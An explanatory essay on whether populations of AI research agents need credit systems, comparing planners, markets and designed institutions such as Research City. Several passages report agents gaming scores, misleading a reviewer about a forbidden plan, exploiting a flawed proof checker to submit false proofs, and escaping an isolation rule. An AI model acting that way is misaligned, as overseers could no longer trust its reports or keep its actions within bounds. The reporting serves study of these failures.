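In mathematics, a proof checker can replace the empirical test. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture, a claim from 1611 about the densest way to stack spheres. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and after years of work the referees said they were 99 per cent certain that it was correct but could not check all of it. Hales and his colleagues then rewrote the proof so that proof assistants could check every step, and finished in 2014.

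The author's reputation, the quality of the prose and the elegance of the argument don't affect whether a proof assistant accepts a proof. Unless the checker is faulty, its result is also much harder for the losing side to explain away than the result of an experiment. Agents working on proofs can therefore settle many disputes without persuading one another. But a proof assistant checks only the statement it receives, so someone still has to make sure that the formal version of Kepler's conjecture, for example, matches what Kepler meant.

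## The view that one AI system could carry the norms itself

A proof assistant can determine whether a proof is valid, but it cannot make a researcher publish the proof or try a neglected method. The hope of credit encourages human scientists to do both, because they have separate careers and compete for positions such as professorships. If a thousand researchers were copies of one AI model, and each wanted only for the community to learn the truth, none of them would gain by hiding a result from the others, inventing one, or leaving the tedious work to somebody else. Credit would therefore not be needed to correct their motives.

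### The argument from shared aims

Several writers have made parts of this argument about workers in general. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered emulations, which are software copies of human brains. Every copy of a saved emulation starts with the same loyalties. Shulman argues that copies whose motives stay identical could solve collective action problems without laws. In these problems, everyone does better if all contribute, but each does better still by leaving the work to others. For example, a group of copies that found a way to make emulations more productive could profit from it without patents, because its members would all refrain from making so many copies of themselves that their wages collapsed.

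Copying an AI system would not by itself make the copies cooperate. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, lists "perfect co-operation" among the possible advantages of digital minds, but says that copied humans might cooperate no better than people do today. Copies of a selfish chemist, for example, would all be selfish. The argument therefore depends on what the original system wants, which AI companies can partly control.

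*What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes a hypothetical company in which AI copies do all the work and none pursues private ends at the company's expense. The essay gives only 25 per cent confidence to its picture of such firms. It also argues that a company run as a single mind would still need an outside measure of success, which markets provide through profit and loss.

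None of these works discusses Merton's norms, so the application to science is a reconstruction. It assumes that secrecy and fraud among scientists come from the same conflict of interest that makes an employee shirk. It also assumes that a planner could take over the useful functions of credit, such as spreading researchers across competing methods. Experiments and proof checkers would have to do for the system what profit and loss do for a company.

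Copies may also develop different goals as they gain different experience. Shulman proposes deleting each copy after a limited time and starting again from the saved version. In research, this would lose anything the copy had learned but not written in its notes.

### The six functions in a single system

Disinterestedness is the norm that training could replace most directly. In January 2026 Anthropic published what it calls a constitution, describing the character it wants Claude to have. Anthropic asks Claude to avoid even white lies and to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. In its Model Spec, OpenAI likewise tells its models not to mislead users and to admit uncertainty. Like a university's code of conduct, these documents record what an institution wants, and somebody still has to find out how well the models comply. But a company can train a model's character and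 test it thousands of times before release, while a university has little influence over a chemist's conscience before it hires her. If the training worked, a single system could uphold this norm on its own.

A single system could also do much of what the norm of universalism requires, which is to judge claims without regard to who makes them. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to follow the evidence even where official scientific bodies disagree. A model may still have learned from human writing to trust famous names, but a planner controls everything a reviewing copy of the model reads and can remove the names more thoroughly than a journal with blind review can.

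Copies of one AI system can easily satisfy the norm of communism among themselves by writing all their results to one archive. But scientists outside the system see only what its owner releases.

If a planner had a fair idea of each method's prospects, it could replace the priority rule as a way of dividing labour, as in the invented example with ten researchers. Critics of planning doubt that any one system can know enough about those prospects.

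The iron rule is a special case, because a lone system has nobody to out-argue and might be able to judge how much elegance should count. But human readers can't inspect that judgement, so the system would still have to support its public claims with tests. The tests are fairly safe from manipulation because, as King (2026) points out in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, nature does not try to deceive the experimenter, unlike a business rival or an enemy. He also warns that AI scientists could automate error, and the agents that obtained results but carried on without using them show one way this could happen.

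Organized skepticism is the hardest function for one system to perform alone. Gusev and Bernal Neira had a fresh agent review every result in their experiment. That agent has no stake in the result and has not followed the reasoning behind it, so it may catch a slip the first agent overlooked. It is less likely to catch a mistake that both agents learned in training.

### Research systems with a supervising agent

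Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in February 2025, shows how a single model can combine several of these functions. Asaria and colleagues cite it as an example of a planner, a system in which a supervisor agent decides what every other agent does next. A scientist enters a research goal, such as explaining how a kind of bacterium becomes drug-resistant. The supervisor breaks the goal into tasks and divides the tasks and computing resources among specialized agents, which all run on Google's Gemini model.

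One agent reads the literature and proposes hypotheses. Another reviews them, first quickly and then by searching for published evidence. In its most thorough review, it splits a hypothesis into separate assumptions and checks each one. A ranking agent then runs a tournament, comparing hypotheses in pairs. It simulates a debate between scientists to pick a winner among the strongest hypotheses, and compares weaker ones more briefly.

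The winners gain rating points and the losers give them up, under the Elo system that chess players use. A hypothesis rated 1400 should beat one rated 1200 with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((1200 − 1400)/400)) ≈ 0.76

so an unexpected win changes the ratings more than an expected one. Other agents group similar hypotheses and combine or simplify the best ones. A final agent looks for criticisms that keep recurring and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round. No agent owns a hypothesis or gains anything when it wins, so the system divides labour and criticizes its own ideas without credit.

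One weakness of the tournament is that Gemini both proposes and judges the hypotheses, so a high rating may reflect only the model's biases. When Google tested the ratings on difficult science questions with known answers, higher-rated answers were more often right. That is encouraging, but the result may not hold for research questions, whose answers aren't yet known. In another test, José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had discovered how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria but had not yet published the explanation. The co-scientist ranked the same explanation first after two days. However, the group had published an important part of the answer in 2023, so the system had less to work out than it first appeared.

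Claude's proof about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function is stronger evidence that one model can organize a project. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis and left every mathematical choice to it. Claude produced more than 600 initial ideas, decided which ones its subordinate agents should pursue, and generated about 31 million tokens of mathematics (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word). Mathematicians condensed the argument, reviewers looked for gaps and a proof assistant checked the steps, so the final checking did not depend on Claude alone. A later proof reached the same figures by a different method.

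### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Neither example shows whether training can make a model honest. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on that question. The agents, copies of Claude Opus 4.8, had to devise ways of training ten alignment failures out of smaller models. An alignment failure is behaviour that a model's developers do not want, such as deception or telling users what they want to hear. One of the smaller models, for example, stated things under pressure that it knew to be false.

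For each failure, the agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five public tests. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score each method closed:

(trained score − original score) / (1 − original score)

They then took the geometric mean across the tests, which penalizes uneven progress. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on one test and 10 per cent on another would score 30 per cent rather than 50. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

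Four agents first surveyed the literature, and then five worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Before each attempt, an agent wrote a short paper describing its method but no results. The system froze the paper so that the agent could not revise it after the attempt. Psychologists register their hypotheses in advance for the same reason. Another copy of Claude checked the code, and a separate program scored the trained model. The score and the code then went to a forum and a leaderboard that all five agents could read. Each new attempt began in a fresh session with a file of notes from earlier ones, which is similar to Shulman's remedy for drifting aims.

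On all ten failures, the top-ranked method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven failures for which 28 human researchers had proposed ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. However, the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 noisy scores.

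In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data that raised the score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on a behavioural audit to 65 per cent. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent. An AI system can therefore help train honesty into a more capable successor, at least where researchers already have a test for the dishonesty they want to remove. Subtler dishonesty might survive because nobody has a test for it.

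The shared forum seems to have helped. When Chen and colleagues removed it from a run on flattery, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent, though each condition was run only once. The agents also tended to settle on the same approach. On flattery, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, which was already a prominent approach in the literature. This may not have hurt their results much, since broader exploration was not associated with better scores, and on two other failures the agents switched approach when a different one worked better. Five scientists competing for credit might have tried a wider range of approaches, but nobody ran that comparison.

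A few agents cheated. They had no careers to advance, but they had a score to raise, and that was enough to give some of them a motive to cheat. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent produced training data that imitated the tests, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some attempts involved more than one of these. None of the cheating methods became a reported result.

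### Whether copies share aims

Copies of an AI system can all have the same instruction, "raise your own score", and still work against one another, just as two chess players both want to win. In each round of a public goods game, for example, every player either keeps one unit or contributes it to a pool, which doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all the players. If all 64 members of a group contribute, each receives two units, compared with one if nobody contributes. But a player who contributes gives up a whole unit and gets back only 2/64 of a unit from that contribution.

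Suppose the players are copies of one model. If the operator scores each copy on its own earnings, every copy does better by keeping its unit, whatever the others do. If the operator scores them all on the group's total, each contribution takes one unit from that total and adds two, so every copy contributes. The model's weights, the numbers that training fixes, are the same in both cases.

Copies that recognized one another might escape this. In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter argued that players who know they reason identically should expect to make the same choice, and should therefore cooperate. But a copy would need good evidence that the others had the same instructions and would reason the same way, and agents that have read different documents may not reason alike.

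Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested groups of up to 256 players. They asked three small models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to write strategies for this game and two others. In half the instructions they asked for a strategy that served the group, using words such as "altruistic", and in the other half they asked for a selfish one. Each model then turned its own strategies into programs, and programs from the same model played one another for 20 rounds.

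Changing a few words in the instructions changed how the same model behaved. Willis and colleagues had models write programs to play a public goods game, then tested the programs on every possible course of a short game. Programs that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote to benefit the group contributed 68 per cent of the time, while its selfish programs contributed 8 per cent. Groups made up entirely of selfish programs from GPT-5.4 Mini came close to the worst possible result, but groups of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's selfish programs still did fairly well. Training therefore affects how badly a group of copies can do, but a model's aims in a particular task also depend on its instructions.

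Aiming for the group's benefit did not guarantee a good result either. In a game about harvesting a shared resource, a group of 64 collective programs from Gemini achieved only about half the best possible outcome. In another game, a group could prevent a disaster if half its members contributed, and any further contributions were wasted. The collective programs contributed too often because they had no way to agree on which of them should hold back, so each lacked information about whether its own contribution was needed.

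Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of users who earned more. The results depended heavily on group size.

| Game | Outcome in groups of 4 | Outcome in groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

These percentages run from 0, the worst possible outcome, to 100, the best. In large groups, most users ended up with selfish instructions, which earned more for the individual user but left everyone worse off. The simulation fits rival users better than a laboratory with one owner. The players were also anonymous and could not exchange messages, whereas research agents usually can. But an owner would select agents in a similar way by giving more computing to the copies with the best individual scores and starting new copies with their instructions.

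Törnberg concludes that aligning individual models will not be enough, because even members with shared interests may free-ride. Copies of one system might share interests only in the sense that each has the same instruction to do well, in which case free-riding may still appeal to them. It has no appeal if each copy cares about the group's result, whoever produces it.

### Longino's objection to a single critic

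Even perfectly cooperative copies may share assumptions that none of them thinks to question. The philosopher Helen Longino argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that a community becomes more objective as its members criticize one another from different standpoints. Her examples include early humans' chipped stones. Many anthropologists took them for hunting tools and thought that hunting by men drove human evolution. In the 1970s other anthropologists, many of them women, suggested that women had used such stones to gather and prepare food. The stones fitted both accounts, and careful work within the older tradition was unlikely to expose the assumption that made them look like evidence for hunting.

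According to Longino, different standpoints help only if critics have somewhere to publish, share some standards with the people they criticize, and have enough standing that others respond. A planner could impose these conditions on its copies, but it would have more trouble finding a copy with a different standpoint. *The Denario project* (2025) warns that research agents built on the same data and designs could keep extending existing work and produce fewer changes of theory, though it suggests that designers can reduce this risk.

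One reply is that a single model can argue with itself. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to reason at length before answering, with ordinary models from the same families on 8,262 problems. Another AI model labeled the reasoning. After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 34.5 percentage points more likely than that of the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 to pose and answer its own questions, and 21.3 points more likely to shift perspective. On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it had the wrong starting molecule in mind, while DeepSeek-V3 didn't correct itself and got the answer wrong.

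Kim and colleagues also trained small models on arithmetic puzzles and rewarded only correct, properly formatted answers. The models' reasoning began to include self-questioning and changes of perspective, although the training rewarded neither. Models first trained on dialogues improved faster than those first trained on monologues. Argument within a single model therefore seems to help it reason, at least on problems with known answers.

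But a model that is already confident in a wrong answer may grow more confident as it reflects, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A second agent assigned to disagree can interrupt this, even if it runs on the same model. However, one debate study in the survey found that using different underlying models was critical to good performance. Measurements of shared errors suggest that this is because copies of a model often make the same mistakes.

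Today's models were trained on the arguments about both hunting and gathering, and can argue either side. In that respect, a single model has access to more standpoints than any one anthropologist. A model trained only on the anthropology of the 1950s could also have simulated a debate among ten anthropologists, but probably none of them would have asked whether the stones were for preparing plants. Simulated debate is therefore better at reproducing published criticisms than at raising new ones.

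## The view that copies need designed institutions

The planner in the invented example with ten researchers knew the chance of success for every split, but nobody has such figures for a real research problem. Some researchers conclude that a population of AI agents needs institutions, such as grants, journals and rewards for checking, so that agents that have learned different things can influence what the population does next.

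### Dispersed knowledge

The best-known argument against central planning comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In 1945 he pointed out that much useful knowledge is local and short-lived, such as a shipper's knowledge that a steamer is about to sail half empty. A planner could never collect it all in time, but prices let people act on it without anyone having to collect it. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and manufacturers use less of it, though most never hear about the mine.

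The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made a similar argument about science in 1962. He compared scientists to people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle together. They do best if they work in sight of one another, so that each can respond whenever a piece someone else has placed makes room for another. Polanyi thought that if one person directed all the others, the group would be no more effective than that person alone.

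Asaria and colleagues draw on both men to object that a planner would have to know in advance which questions will be productive, but this knowledge is scattered among researchers or does not exist yet.

Scattered knowledge is less of a problem for copies of one model than for shippers and manufacturers. The copies share their training, and most of what each has learned since is in its logs, which a planner could in principle read. But a planner with a thousand copies would have to rely on summaries. A copy that has spent two days on a failing method probably knows better what to try next than a planner that has read one paragraph about it.

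No one, including a grant panel, knows in advance which questions will be productive, so everyone has to guess. Spreading the decision among many agents helps if they guess differently, but a planner can also back several methods at once.

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares a planner with two simple kinds of market in a simulated economy. The planner did better in every simulated world tested, but the result depends on what information each side had in the simulation. Hayek objected that a real planner could not obtain the information it needed.

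In computing, the idea of organizing programs like scientists goes back to William Kornfeld and Carl Hewitt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their 1981 paper on the "scientific community metaphor" described a programming language called Ether, in which many small programs worked on a problem at once. Like scientists using a library, the programs could add findings to a shared record but could not erase old ones. Some could look for a solution while others looked for reasons it would fail, and "sponsors" divided the computing time among them. Because the programs had no ambitions, this division only determined which work went ahead.

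### What credit means for an agent

Since an AI agent has no career, anyone who designs a credit system for agents has to decide what credit should consist of. It could be computing time for more experiments, or access to something scarce, such as a laboratory robot, a private data set or a journal's reviewers. It could be a record of past work that other agents and grant panels consult. Developers could also turn credit into a training reward, a number they use to adjust a model's weights so that it is more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward.

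Computing power, access and standing motivate an agent only if they would help it achieve an aim it already has. An agent that wants to finish a proof, for example, may work hard for more computing power. A training reward can create the aim, but it is riskier because it affects every later copy of the model. Rewarding agents for each paper that passed review might produce a model that is good at getting papers past reviewers.

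Designers also have to decide who holds the credit. If a single running copy holds it, the credit disappears when the operator deletes that copy, and the designers need a rule for what happens to the credit when the operator duplicates the copy. If the model holds it, ten thousand copies share one reputation, and a careless copy loses almost nothing by publishing a bad result because the damage is spread over all of them. As in the public goods game, this weak incentive matters only if copies care more about their own results than about the group's.

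Törnberg would hold operators responsible for their agents and also give operators the credit for the agents' work. An operator still exists after deleting its agents, and it can lose the right to publish. If it loses something when its copies do poor work, it also has a reason to instruct them better. However, operators may be rival companies, so giving them credit can bring back motives for secrecy and exaggeration that the copies would not have had among themselves.

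### Paying for reviews, failures and replications

Törnberg's design addresses the shortage of reviewers with an "evaluate-to-publish" rule. An operator earns credits when its agents write adequate reviews or make editorial decisions, and spends them when its agents submit papers. If each paper needs three reviews, an operator submitting a thousand papers must supply about three thousand reviews. The number of reviews therefore grows with the number of submissions, though their quality may not improve.

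He would have reviewers judge a paper's soundness separately from its importance. Journals combined the two judgements partly because they had limited space, so they often rejected sound replications and negative results. A journal for AI agents could accept every sound paper and use importance only to decide which ones to recommend. It would treat publication as provisional and link each correction to later papers that relied on the mistake. Provenance records would show which model contributed what, so readers could tell when an author and a reviewer ran on the same model.

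Törnberg designed and runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI agents, according to these principles. Its rules are in a machine-readable file, and a public log records every decision. He describes the journal but reports no results from it, so it is not yet evidence that the rules work. He proposes to test them by giving matched populations of agents the same research tasks under different rules.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a market in which AI agents and human scientists trade data, ideas and laboratory time. The market would pay for negative results, which the priority rule gives scientists almost no reason to publish. A laboratory that had tested a catalyst and found it didn't work could list the experiment in a public registry as a hash, a short code computed from the ingredients, temperature and other settings. Another agent would compute the hash of an experiment it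 was planning. If the two matched, the agent would know that somebody had already run the experiment and could pay to see the outcome. The laboratory could therefore sell its negative result without revealing it first.

Such a registry would work only if laboratories described their experiments the same way, because a different unit or a slightly different temperature produces a different hash. A negative result may also be wrong, perhaps because the catalyst was contaminated. Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that records of failures help agents work faster but can also discourage them from retrying an idea that might succeed under slightly different conditions.

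The market would also divide credit among everyone who contributed to a discovery. Software would log each time an agent used somebody else's data, hypothesis or code, and later income would be shared according to those records. The laboratory that supplied the data and the company that developed the model might each get a share, with the largest going to the human expert who directed the agents. Payment for theoretical work might come years later, once people knew which ideas had mattered.

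A log can show who contributed, but not how much each contribution was worth. Suppose one agent designed a molecule and another found a way to make it. There would be no drug without both of them, so each could claim all the credit. A standard solution is the Shapley value, which is the average difference a contributor makes across every order in which the contributors could have joined. In this case, each agent gets half. But calculating it requires knowing what every combination of contributors would have achieved, and thirty contributors have more than a billion combinations. Tomašev and colleagues accept that exact calculations may be impractical and leave open which approximation to use.

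Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima (2026), in *MACC*, propose a competition in which agents with different owners analyse the same data and post their models, settings and scores on a shared "blackboard". If one agent reproduces another's result under the same conditions, both earn a reward. Agents therefore have a reason to describe their work clearly enough for others to repeat it.

The reward also gives two agents a reason to confirm each other's invented results, which Oyama and colleagues list among the possible attacks. If only successful reproductions are rewarded, an agent that honestly fails to reproduce a result gets nothing, so agents would tend to choose results that look easy to confirm. Tomašev and colleagues would instead hold back part of the discoverer's income until an independent laboratory had reproduced the result. The market would choose the checkers at random and hide the discoverer's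 identity from them, which makes collusion harder.

In *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities*, Lovén (2026) argues that authors should not pay the people who check their work. He compares authors who do to the companies that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their financial products before the 2008 crash. Those products were so complex that the companies could shop around for a generous rating.

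| Designers | What earns credit | Who holds it | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Törnberg | Adequate reviews and editorial decisions | Operators | After the review |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Data, ideas, failed experiments and replications | The people and institutions behind the agents | When others use or confirm the work |
| Oyama and colleagues | Results and successful reproductions | Agents with different owners | After the result or reproduction |
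| Asaria and colleagues | Promising proposals | Labs of AI principal investigators | Before the work |

### Research City

Asking for proposals before work begins lets Research City use what its agents have learned without a planner collecting it. The mayor publishes a call with a short description, a budget and a time limit, and chooses which labs receive it. Each principal investigator in those labs either applies or writes a document arguing against the work. These documents show the mayor what the population thinks of the call.

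Three AI judges then score every proposal separately. One considers whether the method could support the claim, another whether the work is worth the resources it would use, and the third whether it is bold and worth the risk. The highest-ranked proposals receive computing within the call's budget. Each winning investigator later delivers a report that gives the source of every number.

Asaria and colleagues give the investigators different dispositions. Mavericks propose risky work, followers extend work that has shown results, and skeptics propose to replicate or refute the city's own findings. Skeptics compete for grants like everyone else, but never exchange messages with the investigators whose work they check. They receive their grants before anyone knows the test's result, so they earn as much computing by refuting a claim as by confirming it. Labs present their results at occasional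 conferences, which gives them time to try different approaches before they all see which one is ahead.

In the first few calls, labs submitted about 150 proposals, and a few dozen received grants. The method and value judges' average scores were within a point of each other, but the boldness judge's average was about twelve points lower on a 100-point scale. Either few of the proposals were bold or that judge was too harsh. Asaria and colleagues could find out which by having the judge rescore the proposals under different instructions.

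The mayor asked the city to improve the way language models learn, without suggesting a method. The labs read the literature and chose growth, which means building a large model out of a smaller trained one instead of training it from scratch. One of the first labs measured a small gain and asked in its paper whether the computing used for the small model should count, since growth looks better if it doesn't. Another lab reached different conclusions depending on whether it counted that computing.

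The mayor wrote later calls in response to these papers. A lab that had taken no part in the early work proposed to rebuild the whole training process and include the small model's training in the grown model's computing total. It trained three models by growth and three from scratch. The grown models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 17 per cent lower, and from this the lab calculated that growth reaches the same quality with about 30 per cent less computing. The gap between the two methods was nearly a hundred times larger than the spread among the models trained from scratch, so luck in the training runs is unlikely to explain it.

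The experiment may still contain a mistake. The lab built its own version of the training text, and its from-scratch models performed quite differently from those in the earlier paper. Several labs that had never exchanged messages tested whether growth still wins when the comparison includes training the small model, and they did not all agree. The mayor has opened another call to settle the question.

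This disagreement is partly encouraging, because the labs did not simply repeat the city's best-known success. Other labs reported failures too. One found that widening a model late in its training made it unusable, and another found that neither of its two remedies for a demographic bias worked. Asaria and colleagues also asked one group for a proof, short enough to check by hand, that would narrow the range of possible values for R(5,5), a famous unknown number in combinatorics. The group found none, and instead of inventing one, it explained where each method failed.

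These results are weak evidence for the institution itself, though. Only Research City's builders have reported on it, and nobody outside it has reviewed its papers. Its count of ten thousand researchers includes every agent that has ever done research there, and its grant system has completed only a few rounds. The builders have not yet compared it with a planner or an unorganized group that had the same amount of computing. The closest precedent they cite is a 2025 experiment by Tennison Liu and colleagues, in which 16 agents with principal investigators, review panels and reputations produced better and more novel findings than independent agents with the same budget.

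Asaria and colleagues suspect that a planner, unlike the city, would have needed to spot the accounting problem for itself. This is doubtful, because the first labs had already raised the question in their papers. The human mayor read those papers and wrote the next call accordingly, and a planner could have done the same.

### Objections to credit systems for agents

Competition for grants can attract too many proposals, as in the small Research City call that drew almost a hundred. This is a problem even if AI judges can read them all, because judges make mistakes. If all the proposals are equally good and the judges' errors have a standard deviation of ten points, the top score will be about 15 points too high on average among ten proposals and about 25 points too high among a hundred. More proposals also raise the chance that one is excellent, but the judges have to be accurate enough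 to recognize it. Asaria and colleagues suggest an application fee, a limit for each lab or a quick first screening, but have not chosen among them.

Agents or their operators may also farm credit by doing worthless work that is rewarded. Törnberg expects that some operators would submit superficial reviews to earn the right to publish, and suggests having other agents review the reviews. Tomašev and colleagues worry that laboratories would run meaningless experiments to collect fees for negative results. They propose that each laboratory leave a deposit, which it would lose if an audit found that it had farmed or faked results.

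A deposit protects the registry only if audits are frequent enough. Suppose that faking a failed experiment costs almost nothing, that the deposit is five times the fee, and that a laboratory loses both when an audit catches it. Faking is then profitable unless audits catch more than one fake in six. Larger deposits would allow fewer audits, but Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that deposits favour rich institutions.

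Early winners may pull ahead of equally good rivals, as they do in human science. Suppose two equally good labs each start with one success, every grant leads to another success, and each lab's chance of the next grant equals its share of all successes so far. After a very large number of grants, there is a one in five chance that one of the labs has received more than 90 per cent of them. To limit this, Asaria and colleagues could hide reputations from the judges, or hold a lottery among proposals close to the funding line. A lottery sometimes rejects the better proposal, but this does little harm when the judges can barely tell the proposals apart.

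Designers may also be borrowing rules from human science that AI agents do not need. Human scientists choose their own topics and care about their careers, so funders have to attract them to a problem. Copies of a model will usually work on whatever their operator assigns. The five agents that Anthropic set to work on alignment failures shared a forum and a leaderboard, and they did well without grants.

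Supporters of grants can reply that computing is scarce even if the agents are unselfish, so somebody has to decide which experiments to run. Sponsors can use grants to make that choice without motivating anyone, as Ether's sponsors did. But this reply supports only using proposals and judges to choose the work, not making an agent's future depend on how often it wins, which would give it a reason to exaggerate. An owner whose agents are all copies of one model could keep the proposals and judges but drop the reputations. If the agents belonged to rival companies, those companies would still need some reward for sharing and checking results.

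Asaria and colleagues add that large populations organize themselves whether or not anyone designs rules for them. Within days, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had mailboxes, recruiters, a way to veto plans and one agent that handed out many of the tasks. *Agensh* (2026) describes a harmless case, in which up to 1,024 coding agents chose their own collaborators and divided the work without a manager. Specialized roles appeared once there were 128 agents. However, neither case shows that designed rules would have worked better, and the OpenAI agents got around the company's rule that they should work in isolation.

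### Planners compared with decentralized teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams that had the same total computing budget. In some teams, a coordinator divided up the task, checked the other agents' work and combined it. In others, the agents were peers who debated until they agreed. The percentages below are average success rates across the models tested.

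| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Team of peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |

The kind of task mattered much more than whether a team had a coordinator. Teams with a coordinator and teams of peers both did well at financial analysis, where agents could study a company's filings, news and operations at the same time, and badly at planning in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. Teams with a coordinator did better than teams of peers on two of the five tasks and worse on three.

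Coordinators did seem to limit the damage from mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimated from the agents' logs that errors multiplied 4.4 times with a coordinator, 7.8 times among peers and 17.2 times among agents that did not communicate. These figures measure the extra work that mistakes caused, but the proportion of failed tasks differed much less. The coordinator both assigned and checked the work, so a population might get the same benefit from a separate reviewer without a planner.

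Other experiments give conflicting results. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports that coding teams of up to five agents worked faster with preassigned tasks. Their median speed was 1.36 times that of one agent, compared with 0.88 times for teams that had to organize themselves. Dochkina's *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), which tested up to 256 agents, found that teams did best when agents worked in a fixed order but chose their own roles. These teams did 14 per cent better than teams with a central coordinator and 44 per cent better than fully independent ones. Less capable models did better under a rigid structure.

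A team of agents may not be worth using. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with separate planning, acting and criticizing roles only matched a single agent, even when the team had two to three times as much compute.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, used tasks closer to research, such as formalizing a mathematical proof and designing a structure. Their agents worked for 12 hours in teams of ten and could read and post notes in a forum. Teams with a manager that assigned the work did worse than teams of equals. The experiment used a fairly small model, so the manager may have been a poor planner, but the result suggests that appointing a manager does not always help.

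Dividing a population into separate teams also helped. With a hundred agents, ten teams of ten did 8 to 30 per cent better than a single team of a hundred on the four tasks where Wang and colleagues compared them. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N separate attempts is expected to score

μ + σa_N

where a_N is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. On one machine-learning task, single agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, while teams of ten had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5. The best of a hundred separate agents should therefore score about 82, and the best of ten teams about 92. Sharing within a team raises its average, and having several teams gives the population more chances of an unusually good result. A single team of a hundred has only one chance.

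This supports Research City's separate labs more than its grants. Wang and colleagues also had a verifier that could score every attempt, so they could reliably pick the best one. When fallible judges do the scoring, the top-scoring attempt may be the one they most overrated, as in the example with a hundred proposals.

Asaria and colleagues plan to give Research City, a planner and an unorganized group the same calls and computing. AI reviewers would score the papers, and human reviewers would read those above a certain score. The team has not decided how long the comparison should run. A short one could miss both the benefits of letting labs build on one another's work and the harm from early winners pulling ahead.

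## Whether norms hold when breaking them earns credit

The planned comparison between Research City, a planner and an unorganized group would measure which produces the best papers, but it might not show whether agents stay honest when honesty loses them credit. That question is the first point on which people who trust training disagree with people who want designed institutions. If agents keep a norm from their training or instructions even when breaking it would earn them credit, a company can concentrate on the agents themselves. Otherwise, somebody has to make sure that breaking the norm doesn't earn credit.

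### A hundred agents and a flawed checker

Google DeepMind set a hundred agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures to study how a large group collaborates. Clark (2026), a co-founder of DeepMind's competitor Anthropic, describes in the newsletter *Import AI 472* how the agents began to cheat instead. The Next Web gives more details in *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

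All the agents ran on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but each had its own mathematical persona. The conjectures ranged from simple exercises to unsolved problems, and the agents had to write their proofs in a formal language so that a program could check them. They could post on a public board, send one another private messages and read a shared library. Whenever the checker accepted a proof, the system added it to the library and closed the problem to everyone else. The agents therefore worked under a strict priority rule, with automatic disclosure of every success.

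Their instructions said that proofs had to be mathematically genuine and that "any attempt to bypass verification will be detected". Only the checker enforced the rule, and it had a flaw.

The run began at 11:18. By 12:15 the agents had properly solved 37 problems, and an agent called prover-theta had found the flaw after getting stuck on another. Over the next 27 minutes, the agents "solved" the remaining 34 with false proofs. The average time per problem fell from 92 seconds to 48, although the remaining problems probably included the hardest.

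DeepMind sorted the hundred agents by how they responded.

| Group | Agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Ignored the ban and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5 | Held back at first, then used the flaw |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to use the flaw and reported it, warned others or protested |
| Unaware | 62 | Went on looking for real proofs |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 24, or 63 per cent, refused to use it. Of the 29 that held back at first, only five gave in, though they had to resist for less than half an hour. Across all the agents, 86 per cent obeyed the ban, but that figure overstates their restraint because it includes 62 agents that never knew they could break it.

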